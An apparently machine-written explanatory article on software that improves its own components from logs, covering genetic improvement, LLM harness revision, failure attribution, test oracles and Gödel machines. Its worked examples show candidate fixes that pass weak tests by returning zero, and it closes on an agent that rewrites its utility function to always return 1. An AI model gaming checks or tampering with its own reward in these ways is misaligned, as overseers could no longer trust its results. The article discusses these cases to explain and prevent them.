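# Software that improves its own components from logs of use and failure

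## What it means for software to rewrite itself from use

Self-improving software records how its parts behave in use, generates new versions of the parts that fail, tests those versions and puts the better ones into service. A vocational rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik schedules and documents its work with a program called Janus Manager, in which a function that searched for free meeting rooms crashed when a user left out the time of day. The program logged the error and the input that caused it. After the last user logged off that night, the system ran hundreds of altered versions of the function through a set of tests and found one that defaulted to 8 a.m. when it could not read a time.

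*Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers deleted one superfluous edit from the proposal and accepted the rest. The case is tiny, but it includes nearly everything found in larger systems of this type.

### The basic terms

The meeting-room function is a component, a part of a system that someone can replace without replacing the rest. A tool that a program calls, a workflow, or a prompt (the text that instructs a language model) can also be a component. An execution trace records the inputs, actions, outputs and errors of one run. Janus Manager keeps traces only of runs that end in an unplanned exception (an error that stops a Python program), so it doesn't log runs that finish with a wrong answer. For each failed run, it stores the arguments of every function call between the user's request and the point of failure.

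Each altered version is a candidate until it replaces the current one. Some systems keep an archive of earlier versions and can create new candidates from them, including from versions that are not the current best. A fitness function scores a candidate based on its test results. In Janus Manager, the score is the share of tests the candidate passes.

Every test also needs a test oracle, which decides whether an output is right. Janus Manager makes new tests by varying the input that caused the crash, and its oracle is crude because it accepts any result as long as the same exception does not recur. Haraldsson and colleagues admit that this can give developers false confidence and give candidate fixes the wrong score. The meeting-room fix happened to be sensible, since the original code already defaulted to eight o'clock when the time field was missing altogether, but a fallback to midnight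 would also have passed the new tests.

Patch overfitting, where a change passes the available tests but is wrong on other inputs, is not rare. In *ARJA*, Yuan and Banzhaf (2017) ran their repair tool on 224 real bugs in Java programs. The tool produced a patch that passed every test for 59 of the bugs, but a correct patch for only 18.

The acceptance rule is the condition that a candidate must meet to replace the current version. In Janus Manager, the candidate must pass every test, and a developer must then approve it.

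More recent systems contain a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. The model alone only returns text. It needs a harness to act as an agent, which takes actions and reacts to their results. The harness consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model. It does not include the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

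Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had agents revise their own harnesses under an acceptance rule that involves no human at all. The rule compares the candidate's pass rate with the current harness's on two sets of tasks. With Δs and Δv for the two differences, a candidate goes in if

Δs ≥ 0, Δv ≥ 0 and max(Δs, Δv) > 0,

in other words if it does worse on neither set and better on at least one.

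### Search, validation and test sets

What a reported gain is worth depends on which tasks produced it. Three sets need separate names.

| Set | Does the improver see its failures? | Do its scores influence acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | Yes | Often |
| Validation set | No | Yes |
| Test set | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues' second set is a validation set by the definitions in the table, because its scores help determine which candidates are accepted. They call it "held-out" because the model that proposes changes never receives its traces.

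Picking the candidate with the highest validation score favours lucky candidates, so the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose that ten candidates are all exactly as good as the current version, which solves each of 40 validation tasks with a probability of one half. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the best of the ten will on average score about 62%. Publishing that score would mean claiming a gain of 12 points, although the winner is no better than the current version and would average about 50% on fresh tasks.

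*HarnessBank* (2026), another study of harness revision, chose a harness on one group of tasks and then scored it on a separate group, as a test set requires. If a team adjusts its method after seeing the test score and then runs the test again, it has begun to use the test set for validation.

### Four kinds of change

The literature uses "self-adaptive", "self-evolving" and "self-improving" loosely, and at least four different things go under these names.

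Self-adaptation reconfigures parts that already exist. For example, a web service can start extra server processes when traffic rises because its designers foresaw the situation and programmed the response. *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) notes that classical self-adaptive systems can tune parameters, rearrange components and scale resources, but cannot generate new code.

Self-extension adds new functions to a running system. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix when the system has no function to compute them. The system first writes test cases from the request. It then writes a function that calls the matrix-multiplication routine already in its library, runs it in an isolated process, and writes further tests for the finished code. If all the tests pass, the system adds the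 function to its library without restarting, and any later request can use it. The same language model writes the function and the tests, so a misunderstanding of the request can affect both, and the tests may not catch it.

Replacement swaps an existing part for a better version that does the same job, as Janus Manager did with its meeting-room function. This is riskier than adding a new function, because a bad replacement can break something that worked, while a new function that fails leaves the user about where he was before. Acceptance rules for replacements therefore usually compare the candidate with the current version, rather than only checking whether it passes some tests.

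In recursive self-improvement, a system changes the procedure it uses to improve itself, so that it becomes better at producing later improvements. An early attempt was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It stored its rules of thumb for solving problems as data in the programming language Lisp, so it could alter and test the rules that guided its search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that EURISKO's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

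In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. A system that repairs a hundred functions in a hundred nights with an unchanged search procedure has improved the functions, but not the procedure it uses to repair them.

*Self-Harness* is a harder case because the model that proposes changes runs under the harness it is changing, so an accepted edit could in principle lead to better proposals in the next round. The evaluator and the acceptance rule, however, stay the same. Calling the process fully recursive would require evidence that earlier edits made later proposals better. A rising pass rate would not be enough evidence, since it would also rise if the proposals never improved and the gains from equally good proposals accumulated.

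*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines self-evolution by the "locus of autonomy", or who is in charge, as well as by the algorithm. In a conventional pipeline, engineers select the data and schedule the updates, while a self-evolving agent learns continuously from its own experience. Janus Manager only partly meets this definition, since its developers make the final decision on every change.

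The two systems for self-extension also differ in whether developers review the new code. Fahim and colleagues imagine the user as the only human left in the process. In *ReqEvolve*, which builds on their system, the user tries out the new function at once, but developers inspect and harden the code before anyone else gets it. Any of the four kinds of change can happen with or without such a review.

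Retraining the model can also improve a system, without changing the software around it. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which they call the scaffold and others call the harness. Retraining changes only θ. It is slow and expensive, and its effects spread through everything the model does. Changing Σ alone is usually faster and easier to undo. Retraining is a separate subject, and the evidence relevant here concerns Σ and ordinary software that contains no model.

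### Where the idea comes from

The feedback loop itself comes from research on self-adaptive systems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe such a system as a program in two layers. The managed system does the work for its users, and the managing system watches over it and adjusts it. The managing system goes through a cycle that they trace to a 2003 paper by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess:

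1. Monitor the environment and the system's own state (in a web service, measure the response times).
2. Analyse whether the system meets its goals and, if not, what the options are.
3. Plan the adaptation (settle on two more server processes).
4. Execute the plan.

All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, which is the K in MAPE-K. Janus Manager fits the pattern fairly well, since it monitors by day and analyses and plans by night. It differs in the third step, planning, where it searches for new code instead of choosing among adjustments that the designers had prepared. The developers carry out the fourth step, execution.

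That search comes from genetic programming, which looks for programs by repeatedly varying a population of them and keeping those that score well. Genetic improvement applies this kind of search to existing software, to repair it or make it faster. *Genetic Improvement of Software* (Petke, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field comprehensively. Bug repair is the largest topic, and more than a third of the work concerns properties such as speed, memory or energy use.

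For most of its history, genetic improvement was done offline. Researchers copied a program, improved the copy in a laboratory and then had to persuade the developers to adopt the result. Haraldsson and colleagues moved the search for improvements into a live system, drawing on software engineering researcher Mark Harman's idea of a "dreaming device" that improves itself while idle. *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020), a workshop report, lists Janus Manager and Facebook's SapFix among several implementations in use. The field is still active since the arrival of language models, and its website, Genetic Improvement of Software, lists a workshop and a tutorial in 2026.

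The more ambitious idea that a machine might improve its own ability to improve is older. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 got better through play, but its learning algorithm never changed. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", but he offered no algorithm for it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving learning procedures as well as solutions in 1987, and in 2003 he described the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would be an improvement. This history follows a survey by Ren and colleagues, which Schmidhuber co-wrote and which covers his work at length.

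A shortage of plausible new code limited all of these lines of research. Much genetic repair reuses existing code. GenProg, the best-known tool of that kind, rearranges statements already in the faulty program, and a typical repair in Janus Manager replaced one line with a similar line from elsewhere in the system. If the right line exists nowhere in the program, such a search has to assemble it from small random edits, most of which are useless.

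Language models changed this because they can write a function that has no precedent in the program, and can read an error message and a task description before writing it. Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to a much smaller search space, since older systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, whereas a language model works with text that already has meaning. Language models also introduced a new component to improve, the harness. Experts had written most harnesses by hand, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a harness that suits one model may suit the next one badly, so the work starts over with each release.

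### What kinds of evidence there are

Claims about self-improving software rest on five kinds of evidence. Theory can establish what must hold for every program that satisfies certain assumptions, but not whether any program in use satisfies them. Laboratory work in genetic programming can show, under repeatable conditions, whether a search finds better programs or correct repairs on problems the researchers chose. Observation of systems in daily use can show whether the loop handles failures that nobody selected, but there is usually no comparable system without the loop to measure against. Controlled experiments with language-model agents can hold the model fixed while the harness or tools change, which lets researchers attribute a gain to that change. With a proper test set, these experiments can also show whether the gain carries over to new tasks. Safety experiments test for misevolution,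 which is harmful change that arises from an agent's own process of improvement, with or without an attacker. They can show that a particular harm is possible and whether a particular check stops it, but much less about how often the harm would happen in ordinary use.

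## How logged failures become a new version of a component

Suppose a program has a function that reads the amounts of money users type into a form. In one month the program calls this function 1,000 times, and 60 of the calls end in an error. In 41 of the 60, the user typed a European number format, such as 12,50 for twelve and a half. The function rejects this format because it accepts a comma only as a thousands separator, as in 1,250.00. In another 12 the field was empty, and in the remaining 7 the function could not reach a remote service that checks currency codes.

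Turning these errors into a better function takes nine steps, though some systems merge or skip a few. The regression test in the fourth row checks that something that used to work still works.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Calls in daily use | Execution traces of failures and successes |
| Group | Traces of failures | Distinct problems, each with a count |
| Attribute | A group of failures and similar calls that worked | A probable cause, or "unresolved" |
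| Build tests | Failures the component caused, and a sample of successes | Repair tests and regression tests |
| Generate | The current code, the failures and the diagnosis | Several candidates |
| Score | Candidates and tests | A score for each candidate |
| Accept | Scores of the candidates and of the current version | One winner, or no change |
| Release in stages | The winner | Results from a growing share of real calls |
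| Roll back | Signs of harm after release | The previous version, back in service |

### What to record

A trace is useful for repair if someone can use it to run the call again. It needs to record the exact input, the function's version and settings, any replies from outside services, and the output or error. A log line that says only "invalid amount" shows that something failed, but doesn't contain enough information to test a repair.

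Missing fields make an agent's failures harder to locate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each step they recorded which part of the system acted, its full input, its output, and the raw logs of any tools it used. They then had language models look for the step where each run went wrong. Given complete traces, the best method that only read the trace found the right step in 30% of the runs, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. An older benchmark, Who&When, stores only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its 184 failures from such logs.

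Later steps can't make up for a field that nobody logged, but logging everything is a problem because full inputs often contain customers' data.

### What successful calls add

Many loops keep traces only of failures, as Janus Manager does. The 940 successful calls are worth recording too, first because they show how often the function fails on a given kind of input. Without them, nobody can tell whether it failed on 41 of 41 European amounts or 41 of 500. If no successful call contains a decimal comma, the function failed on every amount that had one, and the number format is a much more likely cause than chance.

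Successful runs can also reveal sequences of steps worth combining into a single tool. If the program nearly always reads an amount, converts its currency and then rounds it, one function could do all three. A language-model agent would then choose a tool once instead of three times, which removes two chances for a mistake. But frequency alone is a poor reason to combine steps, because users may be repeating them to work around a defect, and a tool that automates the workaround makes the defect harder to notice.

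The third use is to preserve behaviour that already works. A repair for 12,50 could easily break the handling of 1,250.00, and only the record of successful calls contains examples of that second format.

A call counts as "successful" here if the function raised no error, even if its result is wrong. For example, when a German customer types 1.250 to mean 1,250, the function parses it as 1.25 without raising an error, and the call is logged as one of the 940 successful ones.

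### Grouping the failures

Duplicates must be removed before failures are counted, because a customer who presses the button five times leaves five traces of one event. If all 41 European amounts came from one person, the count would be little evidence of how widespread the problem is.

Sorting the remaining failures by cause is harder. The 41 rejected amounts and the 12 empty fields may produce the same message, "invalid amount", although they need different repairs. A single cause can also produce several messages. Agent failures are even harder to sort, because a failed run often has no error message, and a label such as "task incomplete" covers many unrelated mistakes.

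*ProbeAgent* (2026), a method that searches for agent failures in generated environments, collected 1,244 explained failures and produced 536 descriptions from them. In one of these, an agent hands a customer over to a human, treats the job as finished and skips the closing actions that the rules require. A developer can see what to change from a description that precise. But each description covers just over two failures on average, so many problems will look like one-offs. Coarser groups would recur more often, but they would mix causes that need different repairs.

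A common compromise is to sort failed runs with a script before a language model reads a sample of them. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a method for revising harnesses, uses scripts to group failed runs by features visible in the trace. A language model then reads representative runs from each group and looks for related runs that succeeded. This saves a lot of reading, but if a group contains two problems and the representative runs all show the same one, the model misses the other.

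### Component, model, environment or task

A failure may come from the component, the language model if there is one, the environment or the task itself. In the example, the component fails on the 41 European amounts because its rule about commas is too narrow. The 7 failed currency checks come from the environment, and an improver that mistakes them for a code fault may well "repair" them by removing the check. The 12 empty fields come partly from the task, because nobody specified what the function should do when there is no amount to read.

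*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming the agent, because a faulty test looks just like a faulty agent. Its method is to rerun the failed task with one condition changed and see whether the failure persists. If someone repeats both groups of failures an hour later with the same code and input, the 41 European amounts fail again but the 7 calls succeed, so the failure of those calls depended on the remote service.

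A fault in the environment can still require a change to the component. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026), which argues for a design but doesn't test it, describes an agent that computes response times from a company's server logs. The agent begins to fail when an update renames a field in the logs. The field will keep its new name, so the agent needs a new parser. If the cause were an outage, the sensible response would be to wait or try again. An improver therefore has to judge both where the cause lies and whether it will last.

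Some failures don't fit any single category. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses nine labels for causes, including the agent, its authority to act, the environment, the evaluator and the stand-in for a human user. A reviewer can name one primary cause and several contributing ones. If two source systems disagree about whether a parcel was shipped, the case can stay contested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats "unresolved" as the correct verdict when the evidence can't separate the possible causes. When the traces don't establish a cause, Wang and colleagues' system changes what it logs or runs a targeted comparison before it tries a repair.

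Telling whether the model or the harness caused a failure is harder still, because each affects how well the other works. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks while changing either the model or the harness and keeping the other fixed. On 45 tasks that required repairs to existing software, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31% when both used the Codex CLI harness. With the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek solved 32% and MiniMax solved 63%. Judging by the Codex CLI runs alone, MiniMax would seem the weaker model. In such a case the failures come from the combination of model and harness, and changing either one could fix them.

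### Accommodating a model or repairing the harness

The improver can usually edit only the harness, the software around the model, so it is prone to treating every failure as a fault in the harness. *ECDYSIS* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harness edit. Model-specific accommodation makes up for a weakness of the current model, for instance by adding reminders or banning an action the model misuses. Harness-level repair corrects a defect in the harness itself, such as a wrong description of a tool.

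Their clearest case of accommodation comes from a simulated shop. A customer returned an item without saying where the refund should go, and the model chose a gift card. The correct answer in the evaluation was a refund to the original payment method, so the improver changed the harness to reject any other destination. The edit prevents that mistake, but it also blocks gift card refunds for customers who ask for them, which the shop's policy allows.

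In the same shop, a note in the harness said the model could still cancel an order after modifying it, but the cancellation tool rejected such orders. The edit corrected the note, which is a repair. Cui and colleagues also classify a change to a simulated airline as a repair. The model had looked up a booking by "updating" the baggage count to its existing value, which left a spurious entry in the payment history and could distort later refunds. The edit blocks updates that change nothing. This classification is debatable because a better model would have used the lookup tool, but the block also protects the payment history from any other model that makes the same mistake.

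A single failure seldom shows what kind of edit to make. Cui and colleagues argue that failures which recur across different tasks are a better signal, because they are more likely to come from a shared mechanism than from one odd decision by the model. Their system, Ecdysis, therefore collects the failures from a whole round and prioritizes groups that cover at least two different tasks. It makes one combined edit to the harness per round, whereas the method they compare it with makes a separate edit for each failure.

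But a model's weaknesses also recur. A model that is poor at dates will keep failing on tasks that involve dates. The paper's own results support this. Each method started from the same hand-tuned harness and revised it using the failures of one small model, Qwen3-8B. The revised harnesses were then tested on new tasks with that model and four others, and the edits were classified by hand.

| Method | Average accuracy on the test set | Share of edits that accommodate the model |
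|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned starting harness | 60.2% | – |
| One edit per failure | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Failures grouped across tasks | 64.6% | 75.6% |
| Grouped, with a separate analysis | 69.6% | 45.5% |

Grouping alone made accommodation more common. Its share fell only when language models in several roles discussed the failures before any edit. One role proposed a minimal change, and another looked for triggers that were too broad or would block legitimate actions. Cui and colleagues accept that recurrence does not show whether a failure comes from a weakness in the model or a defect in the harness. Recurrence is an easy way to decide which failures deserve attention, but a person or a program still has to read the evidence.

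The shares are rough, because five of the paper's authors classified the edits themselves and there were few edits to classify (75.6% would be 31 out of 41). Grouping raised average accuracy across five models while the share of accommodating edits also rose, so an accommodating edit may still carry over to other models. Models share many weaknesses, and a reminder written for one may help another.

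When a failure recurs across users, that is evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't show where the cause is. In the money function, the failures on European amounts and the failed currency checks both recur across users, but the code causes the first and an outage causes the second. Running the tasks again with a different model tests more directly whether the model is the cause, though it can't rule out a weakness that both models have.

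### Finding the faulty step in a long trace

An ordinary program usually raises its exception at or near the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can make a bad decision early and show no sign of it until many steps later. Researchers call the search for that decision failure attribution. They score it by step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method names the exact step, and by agent accuracy, the share in which it names the right agent. Agent accuracy is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, one method named the right step in 30% of runs and the right agent in 66%.

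*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing a failed run back to the mistake that caused it. A language model first works out which earlier results each step used. The method then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what later depended on it, and picks the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one case, an agent fetched a table of the top films at step 12. Another agent overlooked a film when comparing the table with a second ranking at step 16, and the system answered five instead of six at step 19. The fault lies at step 16, because the table was right and the final answer only repeated the miscount.

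With three different models, this method found the exact step in 49% to 53% of the Who&When failures. On a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it found the step in 76% to 80%. Most of that gap probably comes from the benchmarks, since giving a model the whole trace and asking for the faulty step scores 15% to 18% on Who&When and 68% to 72% on the Pro sample. Who&When Pro uses deliberately planted errors, which may stand out more than natural ones. Who&When is also harder because it lacks the agents' inputs. Failures in daily use aren't planted, so even a system with good traces will probably score well below 80% on them.

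Two aids that cost less to run have brought modest gains. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a small statistical model to pick out suspicious steps before a language model judges them, which raised step accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six existing methods. Chen and colleagues raised their step accuracy from 30% to 33% by re-running the system from a suspected step to see whether a change there made the run succeed. In daily use nobody may know the task's correct answer, and without it their trace-reading method found the right step in only 26% of runs.

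Identifying the decisive step in a failed run is difficult partly because experts don't fully agree on which step it is. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for this step as costly and often ambiguous. The experts who labelled the runs for Chen and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.64 on the step in their first round, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

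Definitions of which step is at fault also differ. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3 and a checking agent fails to notice it at step 5. Deng and colleagues would place the fault at step 3, because a correct fact there would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would place it at step 5, because the run was recoverable until the checking agent missed the invented fact. The definition an improver follows therefore determines whether it edits the research agent's instructions or the checking agent's.

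Diagnoses that are wrong about half the time can still be useful. Deng and colleagues passed theirs to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own diagnoses. But a diagnosis this unreliable is only a hypothesis, so the resulting change has to be tested.

### Turning the log into tests

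The other 53 failures, excluding the 7 failed currency checks, become repair tests. Each trace supplies an input but not the correct output, because the function never produced one. For the European amounts, the correct output may be elsewhere in the log. If a user typed 12,50, got an error and then typed 12.50, the second entry shows what the first one meant. The log doesn't show what should happen when a field is empty, so someone has to decide. In this example, the developers want the program to ask the user.

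The developers also pick 200 of the 940 successful calls at random as regression tests. Fifteen of these contain a thousands comma. The expected result of each test is whatever the current version returned, so the tests preserve existing behaviour whether or not it is correct. If the call with 1.250 is in the sample, its expected result is 1.25, and a candidate that reads the amount correctly will fail the test.

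Random samples also miss rare inputs. A format that occurs twice among the 940 calls has a 62% chance of not appearing in the sample. Sampling separately from each kind of input helps if someone has identified the right kinds. The tests also need a stored reply from the currency service, or the next outage will make a good candidate fail.

### Generating candidates

The improver now receives the current code, the failed cases and the diagnosis, and writes several alternatives. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assign failures to the planning, action or memory part of a harness. The model then consults earlier harnesses from an archive, chosen partly for their relevance to the same fault, and proposes several revisions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the improver the whole history of earlier attempts,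 including the bad ones, so that it doesn't repeat them. The paper describes a framework but reports no results, so it leaves open whether this helps.

Generation tends to go wrong when every candidate treats the symptom. Suppose that the improver in the example produces these three:

- Candidate A catches every error and returns zero.
- Candidate B reads every comma as a decimal point.
- Candidate C works out from the position of the comma which format the user typed, and asks the user when the field is empty.

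### "No error" and "right answer"

The winning candidate depends on the test oracle, the rule for judging whether a test passed. One oracle might check only whether the function raised an error. A stricter one compares the result with the expected value or, for an empty field, checks that the program prompted the user. There are 253 tests in all.

| Version | Tests without an error | Tests with the right result |
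|---|---|---|
| Current | 200 | 200 |
| A | 253 | 200 |
| B | 226 | 226 |
| C | 253 | 253 |

Candidate B turns 1,250.00 into 1.250.00, which isn't a number because it has two decimal points, so B breaks the 15 tests with a thousands comma. It still fails on the 12 empty fields as well. Under the weak oracle, A and C tie with perfect scores. If the acceptance rule breaks ties in favour of the shorter patch, which is sensible in other circumstances, A wins and the program then records 12,50 as zero. Under the strict oracle, C wins easily.

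Other tie-breaks can go wrong in the same way if the evaluator passes a version that should have failed. Seong and colleagues rank versions by whether they complete the task and then by speed, and a version that returns zero is faster than one that asks a user. Their evaluator guards against this by comparing what the agent claims to have seen with the real state of the environment and by checking each success criterion separately.

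A real agent can finish its runs cleanly and still score poorly. *When Agents Fail* counts a run as clean if it ends normally and delivers something the evaluator can grade, whether or not it is correct. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, the model Kimi K2.7 finished all 400 of its runs with Codex CLI cleanly and scored 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, only 88% of its runs were clean but it scored 70, so an improver that selected for clean runs would have kept Codex CLI despite its lower score.

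Error logs record crashes but not wrong answers, so an improvement loop that starts from logged errors misses some of a component's faults. If the loop also scores candidate versions by the absence of errors, any change that turns a logged failure into an unlogged one improves the score. To find wrong answers, the system needs a separate source of truth, such as user corrections, a second calculation, or a person who checks a sample of ordinary results.

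### Accepting a candidate

Even with a strict oracle, the total score can mislead, because the tests include all 53 failures but only 200 of the 940 successes. If the improver had never produced C, a rule that compares totals would accept candidate B, which passes 226 tests against 200 for the current version. But B breaks 15 of the 200 successes tested. At that rate across all 940, it would break about 70 calls a month while fixing 41.

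Ecdysis accepts a new harness if the total score on the search set goes up, even if some tasks that used to work now fail. Wang and colleagues require an edit to meet three conditions, written before each validation run: the target tasks must improve, selected tasks that already succeed must still succeed, and the trace must show that the new code or instruction was used. The last condition matters because agents vary from run to run, so a task can improve by chance when the edit had no effect. The weakness of their scheme is that the same agent writes the edit, writes the conditions and decides whether they have been met, without review by a researcher.

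An average can also hide a change in how bad the failures are. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested WorldEvolver, a method that builds up a memory of past experience. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the average score on simulated science experiments from 23 to 30, but the share of fatal failures also rose, from 27.9% to 30.3%. A rule that accepts changes based only on the average score would have accepted this one.

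### Releasing in stages and rolling back

The tests cover only the past month, so they may not include what users type next. A cautious team therefore gives the accepted version a small share of real calls first, or runs it alongside the old one and compares the results before anyone relies on the new version's output. If C is correct, the two versions should disagree only on European amounts and empty fields, and any other disagreement is worth checking.

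The usual problem with a staged release is that it ends too soon. With 5% of the traffic, C would handle about 50 calls in a month, and perhaps 2 of them would contain a European amount. A new fault that affects 1% of calls would have a 60% chance of never occurring in those 50 calls.

Rolling back an update requires the old version, a signal that something is wrong, and a record of why the change was made. *Position* recommends logging where every update came from, so that people can audit and reverse it. Rolling back gets harder once other components depend on the new version, because restoring the old one can break them.

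Monitoring the error rate can miss a bad release. If candidate A goes into service, every European amount will enter the accounts as zero, as will every amount that arrives during an outage. The error rate will still drop from 6% to 0%, so the release will look like a complete success. Once someone notices the problem, a rollback will restore the function in seconds, but the false zeros will stay in the accounts until someone finds and corrects them.

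## What theory proves about programs that rewrite themselves

Testing a new version on one month's calls can't rule out that it will do harm the next month, but a mathematical proof could. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Ren and colleagues treat this program as the theoretical upper limit of self-improvement. Nobody has built a practical version, and more recent work requires statistical evidence instead of proof.

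### The Gödel machine

The machine has a single life of T time steps and can receive a reward at each step. Its goal takes the form of a utility function. In the standard example, utility is the expected sum of all rewards still to come:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the machine's whole internal state, including its program, and Env is the state of the environment. E is the average over everything the environment might do, given s and Env. Time spent computing counts as a loss, since the machine could have earned rewards in that time.

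The original program has two parts. One deals with the environment, perhaps badly. The other, a proof searcher, derives theorems from axioms about the hardware, the program itself, the resources computation uses, the environment and the utility function. The axioms can describe the program that contains them without circularity, because a program can contain a full description of itself, as some programs that print their own source code do.

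A rewrite takes three steps:

1. The proof searcher runs short programs that each write a proof and propose new code.
2. It checks whether the proof ends in the "target theorem", which states that switching to the new code at a certain moment has a higher utility than not switching.
3. If so, and if that moment has not yet passed, the machine runs the new code, which can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

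Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal". The proof relies on the fact that a machine that doesn't switch keeps running its old program, which goes on searching for other rewrites. The utility of not switching therefore already includes any better rewrite that the search would find later. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite worth 10 units of reward, but one more hour of searching would find a rewrite worth 50, and adopting the first would rule out the second. It is then false that switching now has higher utility than not switching, so the machine can't prove it from true axioms. Utility also counts reward over the rest of the machine's life, so a rewrite that led to a harmful one next year would have lower utility.

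This claim is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests. It compares switching now with continuing with the current program, so it doesn't imply that the machine is the best program for its task or that it will ever find a rewrite. The result also depends on the axioms. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Why useful changes rarely have proofs

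Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to install. The machine only has to show whether making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility.

The meeting-room repair in Janus Manager is much harder to prove useful. A proof would need axioms about how the centre's staff phrase their requests, and about how bad it is for them when the program guesses 8 a.m. and they meant the afternoon. Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof, because axioms can include probabilities. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is obtaining an adequate model of a complex learning system and a proof about it.

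The search is also slow. Longer proof-writing programs get a smaller share of the search time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a particular program of 30 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10³⁰. A computer that executes 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 30,000 years to give that program a single step. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the right program would need by itself, but in this example the constant is about 10³⁰. Early rewrites could speed up the searcher, but the machine would have to find them first. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to supply as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to start from nothing.

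The machine must pass over any improvement whose value it can't prove, and some improvements have no proof at all. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limit. He also argues that general results on undecidability concern infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events. This is a fair reply, and verification tools do routinely prove facts about particular programs, but it doesn't shorten the proofs the machine needs.

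### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Another logical problem arises when the new code will also prove things and rewrite itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to describe an agent that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed the problem in 2013.

Suppose that a parent program acts only on proofs in a formal system T and is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The parent can't foresee every situation the successor will meet, so it needs a general argument:

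1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

A parent program that reasons in a formal system T can't prove that everything its successor proves in T is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If T could prove this statement for every P, it could prove it for "1 = 2", and would then prove that 1 equals 2. The parent can therefore approve a successor's action if it has proved that specific action safe, but it can't approve in advance every action the successor may later prove safe.

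A program can prove that its successor's reasoning is sound if the successor uses a weaker formal system. Each generation would then have to reason with weaker axioms than the last, which works against the aim of self-improvement.

The obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't affect every design. If a fixed checker requires a proof for each proposed change, and no change can alter the checker, the system never has to prove that its future proofs will be sound, but the checker can't improve. The Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, and the target theorem for that rewrite must cover what the new searcher will do. Schmidhuber's result concerns only rewrites that have proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't contradict it, though it is a reason to expect fewer of them.

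Reasoning with probabilities may avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that is part of the world it acts on still faces other difficulties. For example, its model of the world has to fit inside that world (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

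### Present goals and future goals

A program that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and aims to maximise a reward between 0 and 1. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

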